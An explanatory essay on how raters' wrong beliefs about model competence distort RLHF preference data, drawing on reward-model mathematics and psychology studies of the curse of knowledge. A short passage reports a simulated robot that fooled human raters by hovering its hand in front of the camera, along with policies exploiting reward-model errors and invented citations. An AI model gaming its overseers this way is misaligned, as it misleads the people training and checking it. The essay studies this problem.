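# How Raters' Wrong Beliefs About Model Competence Distort Preference Data

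## What do raters do, and what do they assume about the model?

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue a passage fluently, but it has no settled habit of answering questions, following instructions or admitting ignorance. Developers then train it in those habits, and much of the data they use comes from people called raters (many papers say "labeler" or "annotator"). Raters give two main kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the rater reads two of the model's answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In a demonstration, the rater writes an answer for the model to imitate. The collected comparisons are the preference data, which developers use to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

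In both jobs, raters judge a piece of text, but they often also guess how much knowledge the model has and whether it could do as well again. This guess is a competence belief. When it is wrong, the feedback may be wasted, or may push the model in a direction the rater would not have chosen.

### One comparison

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot which court rulings allow people to withhold rent when the heating fails. Answer A names three rulings. Answer B explains the general principle and advises the tenant to look up the rulings in a legal database. A rater picks A.

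To train anything, that choice has to become a number. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and treats the choice as a noisy reading of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Similarly, Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in the data is better than the alternatives shown but may still be wrong.

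Nobody knows the scores in advance, so a second neural network, the reward model, learns to produce them from the comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and for each pair training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model starts with A at 0.2 and B at 0.7, it gives A only a 38% chance of winning. When the rater chooses A, training pushes A's score up and B's down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, here 0.62. If A had already led by 3, the push would have been about 0.05, so a label that the reward model could confidently predict barely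 changes the scores.

The next step trains the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, the rule that determines what to do in each situation. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)), from the score. The penalty grows as the policy π drifts from π_SFT, the model they started with. Without a constraint like this, the policy can learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

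Raters take no part in this last step, which the InstructGPT team ran on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The rater's choice on the tenant's question therefore affects how the model answers many other questions. If raters tend to prefer answers that name rulings, the policy learns to name rulings, even on points of law where it has no ruling to cite.

The formula contains r(A) and r(B) but no term for the rater's beliefs about the model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) states the standard assumption that feedback is a function of the human, the example and random noise. Newer methods drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, but *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) notes that they make the same assumptions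 about where preferences come from. That paper's own formula does include a belief about the model's competence. If the rater chose A because they thought the model was a reliable legal researcher, standard training records only that A was the better answer.

### One demonstration

A housing lawyer could also answer the tenant directly, naming the three rulings from memory. Training the model on that answer is called supervised fine-tuning. The answer is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. In symbols, training minimises −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)), where π is the model's probability, x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t.

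Training treats every token of the demonstration as correct, with no rival answer or score. Where the model would have written nearly the same words anyway, its probabilities are already close to 1, so the demonstration changes little. Where it would have written something else, training teaches it to produce the names of rulings at that point, whether or not pretraining gave it any way of knowing them. The lawyer's belief about the model's competence therefore affects the data before training starts, when the lawyer decides what to spell out, what to leave out, and when to write "check this in a database".

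Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts before they collected most of their comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Lambert reports that early pipelines relied mainly on carefully written human answers, but that developers now spend much of their remaining budget for human data on prompts and on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

### Which belief is wrong?

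The rater who picked answer A could be relying on any of three beliefs: that these rulings exist and support the tenant, that the model has learned enough housing law to recall such rulings, or that after training on labels like this one, it will give the next tenant real rulings too. A careful rater can look up all three cases, find that they are real, and still be wrong about the model, which may cite these well-known cases correctly but invent names for more obscure ones.

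Only beliefs about knowledge and about future conduct are competence beliefs. The two can differ, since a model that fails today may succeed after training. Dandekar and colleagues define the relevant belief as the policy a rater imagines the agent will follow after training. They suggest that a rater may base this belief on the agent's current behaviour, on experience with similar agents, or on an estimate of how good such agents could ever get. If so, many raters are probably predicting how the trained model will behave from their impression of the current one.

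OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes simulated robots that OpenAI and DeepMind trained on people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters approved of this apparent grasp. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

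The raters were wrong about what had happened in the clip. They could make this mistake without any view of the robot's skill, and better information about the clip was enough to correct it. Casper and colleagues therefore classify the case as partial observability, meaning that the people judging could not see everything relevant. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats it as a false belief about behaviour, which a training method could account for by attributing the rater's approval to the grasp they thought they saw.

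In a slightly different case, the rater's preference would depend on a belief about the robot's competence. Suppose a rater can see perfectly well that the hand stops safely short of the ball in one clip, and makes a fast grab and just succeeds in another. The rater prefers the first clip because they believe this robot will never manage the fast grab reliably and will usually knock the ball off the table. White lines cannot help, because the rater already sees both clips correctly. Whether the preference is sensible depends on what the robot can learn to do.

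A rough test is to give the rater every fact about the output and see whether the error remains. Both kinds of error can occur together, because a rater who thinks a model is brilliant may also check its answers less carefully, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

### Four terms for the errors

An overestimate is a competence belief above the model's actual competence, and an underestimate is one below it. A cook who tells a beginner to "reduce the sauce until it looks right" overestimates the beginner, while a passenger who explains to a local taxi driver how to find the railway station underestimates the driver.

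Redundant feedback leaves the trained model almost unchanged. A passenger's directions are redundant if the driver would have taken the same road anyway. Misleading feedback moves the model away from what the rater would want if they knew the model's real competence. An experienced hiker gives misleading advice if they recommend the short ridge path to a friend who, unknown to them, is afraid of heights. They would have recommended the valley if they had known.

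Underestimating a model can make a rater's feedback misleading rather than just redundant, and overestimating it can also mislead. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a long road away from it. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and the trained car may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly. If the rater expects poor driving and prefers the long road, a car that could have handled the cliff learns needless caution. This thought experiment shows that both errors are possible, but not how often raters make them.

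Feedback can also be redundant when the rater is right about the model's competence, because the model has already learned the point. The definition of misleading feedback takes the rater's goals as given. Raters' approval of the hovering robot hand was bad feedback, but they would have given it even if they had known the robot's real competence, so the definition doesn't cover it.

### Who the raters are

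For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chose them with a screening test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. They may have disagreed on the rest because their tastes differed or because they had different beliefs about the model, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

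By 2026 the work had become an industry. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Many are specialists, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. Companies also still hire generalists for less. Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York Magazine (2026) describes a project on which roughly 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour, until a new contract offered them the same task for $16.

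The specialists do more than pick A or B. Dzieza found workers writing "golden outputs", which are demonstrations, and "rubrics", which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. Other workers then use the rubrics to grade the model. Beliefs about the model's competence can also affect the data through rubrics, because whoever writes one has to decide which requirements are too obvious to list.

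Language models now make some of the comparisons, and many new teams use no human data at all. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Data sold as human may also include AI judgments. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) quotes a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for handing the work to AI. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often decide which answer is correct, and the label then doesn't depend on a rater's beliefs. Wrong beliefs about model competence matter most where no such check exists, as in law, advice, writing and much professional work.

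### What raters hear about the model, and what they see of it

The limited public evidence suggests that raters are told very little about the model. The published excerpt from the InstructGPT instructions defines helpful, truthful and harmless answers at some length, but doesn't describe what the model knows or where it tends to fail. For borderline cases, raters are asked which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help, which may lead them to picture a human assistant.

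Commercial secrecy has since made the problem worse. The contractors Dzieza interviewed often did not know whose model they were training; managers spoke of "the client" and gave projects code names. Raters also may not stay long enough to get to know a model. Longreads (2026) quotes the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, who between February and April 2026 was "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms".

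Raters must infer what the model can do from whatever is at hand, such as the chatbots they use at home or incidental features of the interface. Lambert remarks, as a practitioner's observation rather than an experimental result, that people can think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. In 2023 Casper and colleagues could find no public research on how the framing of instructions affects raters, but there is some now. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2025) tested interfaces designed to change how people form their preferences. Dandekar and colleagues found in a human experiment that priming people about an agent's capabilities changed their comparisons.

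The choice of prompts and pairs also shapes what a rater can learn about the model. In the 2017 robot system, people compared the clips whose ranking was most uncertain, and the system learned a backflip from about 900 such judgements. Ouyang and colleagues took their prompts mainly from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT, with a limit of 200 per user. Developers now prefer what Lambert calls "on-policy" pairs, which are answers from the current family of models, because different models write differently. Under a typical contract, the developer receives weekly batches for about six weeks and hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth. If the improved model supplies the next pairs, a rater's impression from the first week may be out of date before the contract ends.

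In other projects, raters look for prompts that make the model fail. Some laboratories want rubrics only for prompts that their model cannot yet handle, so Dzieza's interviewees spent hours writing these "stumpers". A person who does this for weeks mostly sees the model fail, which could plausibly lead them to underestimate it, though this is an inference and not a measured effect. The same workers found the failures hard to predict. A model that could solve advanced physics problems might, when asked for transit directions, recommend a change between train lines that do not connect.

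## How well do people judge what someone else knows?

People often have to guess what others know, just as raters guess what a model knows. Teachers guess what a class already understands, and doctors guess how much of a prescription they need to explain. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested such guesses by asking people to predict what others know, or how well they will perform, and comparing the predictions with the results. In all the experiments below, people judged other people, so the findings apply to raters and language models only by analogy.

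Their most common result is the curse of knowledge: people who know something overestimate how far others know it too.

### Traders who knew too much

*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) introduced the term "curse of knowledge", which Robin Hogarth had suggested. It tested a standard assumption in economics, that a better-informed person can work out what a less-informed person will think. If the assumption holds, someone selling a faulty car can predict exactly what a buyer who doesn't know about the fault would pay.

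Let X be the quantity to forecast, I₀ the information that the less-informed person has, and I₁ all of that information plus something extra. E(X | I₀) is then the best forecast from the smaller set. Someone who holds I₁ and wants to predict the other person's forecast should ignore the extra information and answer E(X | I₀). Camerer and his co-authors measure how far people fall short of this with a weight w:

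predicted forecast = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

The parameter w measures how much people's extra knowledge affects their guesses about what others know. It is 0 if they set that knowledge aside completely and 1 if they behave as if everyone shared it. For example, suppose uninformed people forecast earnings of $3.00 a share and the true figure is $4.00. If an informed person guesses that the others forecast $3.40, w is 0.4, because the guess is 40% of the way from their actual forecast to the true figure.

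The researchers gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real but little-known companies, with results up to 1979, and paid them $1 for each forecast that came within 10% of actual 1980 earnings. Two months later, they showed the same reports, with the 1980 earnings added, to two groups of nine other students. These students traded an asset that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average forecast. The true earnings had no effect on the dividend, yet prices settled between the average forecast and the true earnings.

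Another 32 students, at the University of Chicago, made the same predictions without a market, for $1 per accurate guess. They showed the bias too, and the 13 who learned the right answer after every guess did no better than the 19 who got no feedback. Bias among the traders was about half as large as among these individuals, though the difference reached statistical significance for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the less biased traders, who seemed to know that they were less biased and who traded slightly more often. When 31 Chicago students who had not seen the 1980 earnings guessed the first group's forecasts, they made no systematic error, so knowing the outcome is what distorted the other students' guesses.

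One of the eight reports suggests how this could happen. It mentioned that an acquisition had cut Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66 a share. To someone who has seen the $3.66 figure, the 30 cents looks like an obvious clue that any reader would have used, even though it is just one of many details on the page for someone who hasn't.

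People make a similar mistake about their own past. In hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out exaggerate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with accounts of historical events. Readers who had been told the ending could not reconstruct how the events would have looked without it, and did not notice its influence on them. Camerer and colleagues cite doctors who, after hearing a case discussed, think the disease was easier to diagnose than it was.

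### From tapped songs to algebra

Popular accounts of the curse of knowledge usually start with a 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student at Stanford. One participant tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table, and another tried to name it. *The Curse of Knowledge* (2007), a blog post retelling the study, reports that listeners named 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%, while the tappers had predicted 50%. The listeners presumably knew "Happy Birthday" as well as the tappers did, but the tappers overestimated how much the taps conveyed. As the University of Arizona teaching centre UCATT explains, the listeners could not hear the melody that the tappers heard while tapping.

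The twentyfold error in Newton's tapping study is far too large to be a sampling fluke, but it is a poor guide to the usual size of the curse of knowledge. Tapping out a song removes nearly everything that identifies it, so the task allows unusually large overconfidence. Newton's figures also come from a doctoral dissertation, and most people who quote them rely on secondhand accounts.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked experts, intermediate users and beginners to predict how long beginners would need for a complex task, which OpenSesame, a seller of training courses, describes as using voicemail on a mobile phone. The people with the most expertise made the worst predictions. They overestimated the beginners, expecting them to finish much sooner than the beginners actually did. Experts might have differed from the others in some way besides expertise, so Hinds varied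 expertise experimentally in a second study and found the same pattern. Experts in both studies also resisted the techniques Hinds used to correct their predictions. Intermediate users may be better judges, perhaps because they know the task and still remember what was hard about it.

Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino (2003) studied a related problem among 48 trainee secondary-school teachers. They called it the expert blind spot, the tendency of people who know a subject well to misjudge what learners find hard in it. They used elementary algebra, where the same problem can be written as an equation (4x + 15 = 63), a sentence about numbers ("I multiply a number by 4, add 15 and get 63") or a story. In the story, a cleaner works for four hours, receives £15 for travel and takes home £63, and the student has to find the hourly wage.

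Trainee teachers who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve the same problems written in words or as stories. But Kenneth Koedinger and Nathan found that beginners solve simple story problems more often than the matching equations, mainly because they have trouble reading the symbols. For example, a student who cannot yet read 4x + 15 = 63 can still solve the story version by subtracting £15 from £63 and dividing the rest by four hours.

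The trainees ranked the problems in the wrong order, which is a different error from expecting too much of everyone. A teacher who judged every problem 20% easier than it is could still rank them correctly and know where to spend the lesson. The trainees thought equations were easier for beginners than they are, so they placed story problems, which beginners could already manage, too late. However, the study measured the beliefs of a small group who had not yet taught professionally, and it did not follow them into the classroom.

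### Starting from oneself

In the 1999 review *How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know*, Raymond Nickerson proposes that people build their picture of another person's knowledge in stages, beginning with their own knowledge. This would explain most of these results. For example, a chemist who wants to tell a neighbour why the hydrangeas have turned pink would begin with the chemist's own knowledge when judging what the neighbour knows.

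1. The chemist starts from what they themselves know about acids, soil and plant pigments.
2. They remove whatever they recognise as unusual, such as the structure of the pigment. What is left is their model of a person picked at random.
3. They adjust for any group they know the neighbour belongs to. The neighbour gardens, so has probably heard of acid soil.
4. They adjust again for what they learn about this particular neighbour, for instance from a puzzled look at the word "aluminium".

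Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment. People tend to stop adjusting too soon, so their final estimate stays too close to the starting point, or anchor. The chemist can adjust only for knowledge they recognise as specialist, and someone who has used the pH scale every day for twenty years may no longer think of it that way.

Starting from one's own knowledge is often a sensible way to judge what someone else knows. A person who finds a question easy is usually right to expect many similar people to find it easy too. The method becomes less reliable the more the person knows compared with those they are judging.

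Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, measured how people's estimates of what others know changed as they learned the answers themselves over a single session. In the first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated how many untrained students would know it. By the third round, their own score had risen from 43% to 88%, and their average estimate for others had risen from 53% to 57%. A separate group of 100 students answered 44% correctly, so the first estimate was 9 points too high and the overestimate grew with training. Because participants saw each answer before making their first estimate, the initial 9 points may also partly reflect the curse of knowledge.

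The students also became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, as the correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Tullis and Feder distinguish this ability, called resolution, from calibration, which is whether estimates are too high or too low on average. In a second experiment, they showed students the answers to only half of the questions. Calibration worsened only for that half, which is good evidence that learning the answers caused the growing overestimate. Resolution fell slightly for both halves, so repeated exposure to a question seems to make its difficulty harder to judge even when students aren't shown the answer.

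Tullis and Feder tested whether people judge others' knowledge better when they rely less on their own. Their 352 students studied some answers up to three times and others not at all. Half had to answer each question before estimating how others would do, which brings one's own knowledge to mind. The rest estimated first. Those who estimated first relied less on their own experience, but their resolution was no better (0.47, against 0.48). Tullis and Feder conclude that the main obstacle to resolution is a shortage of good clues about other people, which left the students with no better basis for their estimates when they set their own experience aside.

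That result is hard to explain with the simplest version of anchoring, but it doesn't rule anchoring out. In the same experiment, both groups still gave their own experience too much weight. On the researchers' scale, its influence on estimates was 0.55 and 0.48, while its actual value as a clue was about 0.35. Tullis and Feder also say they cannot tell from their data why average estimates rise with learning. Anchoring is one possible explanation, and another is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, which people may mistake for a sign that the question is easy. Susan Birch and colleagues found some support for fluency in 2017. Students who had seen questions earlier, but never the answers, still thought that more of their peers would know the answers.

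People who misjudge what someone else knows because they fail to let go of their own view need to try harder to imagine the other person's view. Those who lack clues about the other person need information, which effort alone will not supply.

### Experts who guess too low

People can also overcorrect in Nickerson's second stage. Experts who are very conscious of their expertise may assume that others don't know things that are common knowledge.

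In 2001, Rainer Bromme, Riklef Rambow and Matthias Nückles asked computer experts and laypeople to estimate how many laypeople knew various specialist computing terms. The experts generally gave lower estimates than the laypeople did. Their estimates were lowest when the experimenters had led them to think of their knowledge as exclusive. For terms that most laypeople knew, the experts' estimates were clearly too low.

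In the same way, a helpdesk worker who has been introduced all morning as "our IT specialist" might explain what a browser is to a caller who has used one every day for years.

These results don't fit well with the idea that the curse of knowledge is a fixed trait of experts. Experts overestimated other people in Hinds's studies but underestimated them here. The tasks differed, however. Hinds asked how long a beginner would need, which leads experts to think back to their own experience of doing the task. Bromme and colleagues asked how widely people know a technical term, and seeing a technical term reminds experts that the knowledge is specialised.

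### Which results hold up

The most direct challenge to the curse of knowledge concerns a 2007 study by Birch and Paul Bloom. They told Yale students that a girl called Vicki had put her violin away, and that her sister Denise had moved it while she was gone. Students who knew where Denise had put the violin thought it more likely that Vicki would look there first, although Vicki had no way of knowing. The effect was weaker when the new hiding place was implausible. Psychologists took an interest because young children fail much simpler versions of this task, and adults seemed to show a trace of the same difficulty.

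In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated Birch and Bloom's work on a larger scale, running seven experiments with large samples. They could not reliably reproduce the finding and estimated the true effect at less than half the size originally reported. They also thought the influence of plausibility was so small that psychologists might need to reconsider whether it matters in everyday life.

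The larger samples deserve more trust, so the violin study is no longer good evidence of a strong bias. Its failure casts less doubt on the other experiments, because the violin story tells participants that Vicki did not see the move, so they know which fact to ignore. People get no such help when they estimate how many others know a trivia answer or how long a beginner will take. In the experiment with 352 students, three rounds of study raised overestimates by roughly one standard deviation compared with unstudied questions, which is a large effect in psychology. The students made those estimates about trivia they had just learned, so the effect may differ in size for a professional's settled knowledge.

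Teachers often overestimate what their students know. Tullis and Feder cite studies that found this across several age groups and subjects, and Michelene Chi and colleagues (2004) found that tutors also credited their biology students with a more complete understanding than the students had. But teachers are fairly good at telling stronger students from weaker ones. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Anna Südkamp, Johanna Kaiser and Jens Möller (2012) found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and students' results.

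The two findings are compatible because a correlation measures resolution, not calibration. A teacher who places every pupil 15 points too high would still get a perfect correlation. Teachers also have months of marked work from the pupils they are judging, while the trivia students had no such record of the people they judged. The teachers' relative success fits the view that good clues matter more than effort.

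Attempts to reduce the bias have mostly failed. In the studies that Tullis and Feder review, it persisted despite explicit warnings, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and financial rewards and penalties for accountants. Feedback also failed in the earnings experiment, which is more surprising because the students were told the right answer after each company. But they had only eight chances to learn, each involving a different company. A person who gets repeated feedback about the same learner might well do better.

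### When to expect each error

People are most likely to overestimate what others know when they themselves know the subject well and no longer notice that they had to learn it. Tullis and Feder suspect that their own participants overestimated less because the students could trace their new knowledge to the study session they had just finished, and so could discount it. A lawyer who has known for decades what "consideration" means in a contract can't trace that knowledge to a recent session. The risk rises further when the person judging knows little about the other person or has just answered the question themselves.

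Experts are more likely to underestimate what others know when something, such as a job title or a page of jargon, reminds them that their own knowledge is unusual. Underestimates are also more likely for common knowledge, partly because there is more room for them. If 90% of people know a word, an estimate can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. People who are unsure also tend to guess closer to the middle of the scale, which raises estimates for obscure facts and lowers them for common ones. Some errors in both directions may therefore come from uncertainty rather than egocentric bias.

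Non-experts can underestimate what other people know when they anchor on their own knowledge. Experiments consistently find that people expect fewer others to know an answer when they don't know it themselves. The formula from the earnings experiment doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the judge knows everything the other person knows and more. Nickerson's stages do cover it, since a judge who starts from their own ignorance and adjusts too little will underestimate how much a more knowledgeable person knows. A parent who knows no chemistry may do this when deciding whether a teenager needs help with the homework.

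## What happens to a learner whose teacher misjudges them?

A teacher's wrong guess about what a learner knows does harm only if it changes how the teacher explains something and the learner then learns less. Most experiments on the curse of knowledge measured only people's guesses. To measure the harm, researchers have to control what the teacher believes about the learner and then test the learner.

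In *Is Underestimation Less Detrimental Than Overestimation?*, Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008) set up a simulated computer helpdesk and gave some of its experts false information about the people asking for help.

### A helpdesk with false information

The researchers paired 45 computer science students, who acted as the experts, with 45 laypeople who studied psychology or the humanities. They tested what the laypeople knew about computers and the Internet, and kept only those with middling scores so that they could overstate or understate each person's knowledge. The members of each pair sat in separate rooms and typed messages to each other for about an hour and a half. The layperson sent six prepared questions about Internet technology, one at a time, and could ask follow-up questions.

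A panel on the expert's screen showed ratings of the layperson's knowledge of computers and of the Internet on six-point scales. Some experts saw the true ratings, while others saw ratings two points too high or two points too low. The researchers asked all the experts to keep the ratings in mind when answering.

Experts who saw inflated ratings made more statements that assumed prior knowledge, such as calling FTP a "TCP/IP-based protocol". Those who saw deflated ratings made more basic statements, such as that HTML is a language for writing web pages. To measure learning, the researchers had the laypeople answer the six questions themselves before and after the conversation. The laypeople averaged about 1 out of 18 points beforehand. The table combines averages from the article with the learning gains and question counts in Wittwer (2005), *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased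 Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*, the doctoral dissertation that first described the experiment.

| Average per pair | Ratings too high | True ratings | Ratings too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms the expert used | 19.87 | 15.60 | 11.13 |
| Words per explanation | 112.63 | 113.36 | 110.47 |
| Points the layperson gained | 6.23 | 8.47 | 6.37 |
| Follow-up questions | 3.80 | 1.40 | 2.87 |
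| – about the meaning of the explanation | 2.40 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| – asking for further information | 1.40 | 0.73 | 2.00 |

Laypeople learned about a quarter less with either kind of false rating than with true ratings. The statistical test compared the group with true ratings against the other two groups combined (F(1,42) = 4.83, p = .03), so it supports the conclusion that false ratings reduce learning but doesn't show that overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful. With about 15 pairs in each group and widely varying scores, either error could be worse than the other by a point or two.

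When a teacher overestimates learners, they learn little because they can't follow the explanation. More surprisingly, underestimating them also does harm. Simple explanations confused almost nobody, but they were no shorter than the others, so the laypeople probably spent much of their reading time on things they already knew. Wittwer and colleagues also cite textbook research in which students who knew a subject well learned more from a harder version of a text than from an easier one. Such readers may skim an easy text, whereas a harder one makes them connect the new material with what they know.

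Laypeople in both misjudged groups asked at least twice as many questions as those in the accurate group. Overestimated laypeople mostly asked what the expert's words meant. Underestimated laypeople seemed more inclined to ask for additional information, but that result is weaker (p = .08), and the overestimated group also asked for more information than the accurate group did.

The experts could have noticed from these questions that something was wrong with the ratings. But their explanations were as technical, or as basic, at the end of the conversation as at the start. Laypeople asked fewer than four questions on average across six topics, so the experts had little evidence to work from. Advisers at real helpdesks may not do much better. Wittwer cites a 1981 study of face-to-face computer advice by Alty and Coombs, who found that experts rarely checked what their clients already knew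 or whether they were following.

This was a small experiment on a single subject, and the researchers supplied the false beliefs. An expert may trust a rating on a screen more than their own vague impression of a stranger, and so be slower to abandon the rating. The result is good evidence that a wrong belief can reduce learning, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much learning people lose when experts form their own beliefs.

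### Showing the expert what the learner knows

Another experiment in Wittwer's dissertation comes closer to that situation, because some of its experts had no ratings. It used the same kind of helpdesk with 60 expert-layperson pairs, and the laypeople's knowledge varied more. In 20 pairs, the panel showed the expert accurate ratings, including how well the layperson understood two technical terms relevant to each question. In another 20, the expert had no panel. In the remaining 20, the panel showed ratings for a randomly chosen earlier participant.

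Raters again scored the laypeople's answers from 0 to 3, and this time Wittwer reports the average gain per question. It was 1.52 points with accurate ratings, 0.99 with no panel and 0.80 with random ratings. Laypeople whose experts had accurate ratings also wrote back about half as often as the others.

Experts needed correct information about the particular person reading their answers. Random ratings reminded them that a real person with limited knowledge was reading, but brought no benefit, so the reminder alone doesn't explain why the panel helped. The difference between random ratings and no ratings was too small, given how much the scores varied, to show that false information is worse than none.

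An earlier helpdesk study by Nückles and Stürz found a similar benefit when laypeople simply rated their own knowledge. The ratings gave experts the kind of information about another person that Tullis and Feder's students lacked. The remedy therefore takes little effort, at least where learners can judge themselves reasonably well.

### Good examples for the wrong learner

The helpdesk experts adapted sensibly to false ratings. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) found, with a much simpler task, that people can make the same kind of mistake without being deceived.

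Twenty online participants saw pictures of a machine and five blocks, labelled A to E. The machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on it, whatever other blocks were there. The participants knew this rule and had to teach it to strangers by choosing examples, each showing some blocks on the machine and whether it lit up. They had to give at least three examples and gave 8.2 on average. They rated their confidence that a stranger would learn the rule at 6.05 out of 7.

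Ten learners saw each set of examples, for a total of 200 learners. Only 52% could describe the rule afterwards. Another 42 learners understood that some combination of blocks was responsible but named the wrong one. Another 45 had theories that the teachers had apparently not thought of, for instance that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the letters had to spell an English word.

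The teachers could have failed because they chose poor examples, or because they chose good examples for a learner with fewer ideas. To find out which, Aboody and colleagues used a mathematical model in which teachers and learners reason about each other:

P_teacher(D | H) ∝ P_learner(H | D)

Here H is the rule and D is a set of examples. The more strongly a set would lead the learner to the right rule, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The learner assumes the teacher chose the examples for this purpose. The calculation depends on which rules the learner considers possible.

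Suppose a teacher shows that B and E together light the machine, but that neither block does so alone. A learner who considers only rules with one or two blocks can work out the answer. Another learner might wonder whether the machine needs B with either E or C. All three examples fit that rule too, and the learner can reject it only after seeing B and C together fail to light the machine. A teacher who never thought of that rule has no reason to show that example.

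The researchers gave the teachers' real examples to simulated learners. A learner that considered 30 simple rules found the right one from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. When the learner considered 120 rules, some of them more complicated, it found the right one from the examples of only 5 teachers.

A second experiment tested this explanation. Another 200 learners first saw how two similar machines worked, which suggested that only the choice of blocks mattered. They then received the same examples as the earlier learners, and 75% of them described the rule correctly. The number who proposed the wrong kind of theory fell from 45 to 7. The extra machines may also have given learners practice, but the large drop in such theories is what one would expect if the teachers had imagined learners who would consider fewer theories.

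These teachers showed a form of the curse of knowledge, in that knowing the rule kept them from imagining most of the ways someone who didn't know it could go wrong. Their high confidence is a further problem, because a teacher who feels sure the lesson worked has little reason to check.

### Teaching an algorithm

In these experiments, nobody can observe exactly how an example changes the learner's mind. Machine teaching, a branch of computer science, avoids this difficulty by making the learner an algorithm. The teacher already knows the rule and looks for examples that will lead a particular algorithm to it, whereas the usual task in machine learning is to find a good rule from the examples available. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes one version in which the teacher chooses a set of examples D within a fixed teaching budget, and the learner's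 result is θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

For example, an algorithm might have to learn the temperature, to the nearest degree, at which an alarm should sound. It could need hundreds of random readings, but a teacher could show it just two, one at 59 degrees with no alarm and one at 60 with an alarm. Choosing those two depends on knowing the learner. If the algorithm looks only at the time of day, the same readings won't help it.

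Most work in machine teaching assumes that the teacher knows the learner perfectly. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, asked how badly teaching can fail when that assumption is false. Their learner chooses among a fixed list of possible rules. Each rule h starts with a weight Q₀(h), which represents the learner's prior knowledge, and loses weight whenever an example contradicts it:

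weight of h = Q₀(h) × (1 − η)^(number of examples h gets wrong)

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the learner reacts to each example. At η = 1, a single contradiction eliminates a rule. The learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The teacher's goal is to find the smallest set of examples that reduces the learner's expected error to a target ε.

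The researchers proved that moderate errors about prior knowledge do limited harm. If the teacher's estimate of every starting weight is at most a fraction δ₁ too low or δ₂ too high, the learner's final error satisfies

error ≤ ε(1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

Suppose the teacher's estimates of the learner are within 20% in either direction and the teacher aims for an error of 4%. The learner's error is then at most 6%. The teacher might use more examples than necessary, but no more than a perfectly informed teacher would need to reach an error of about 2.7%.

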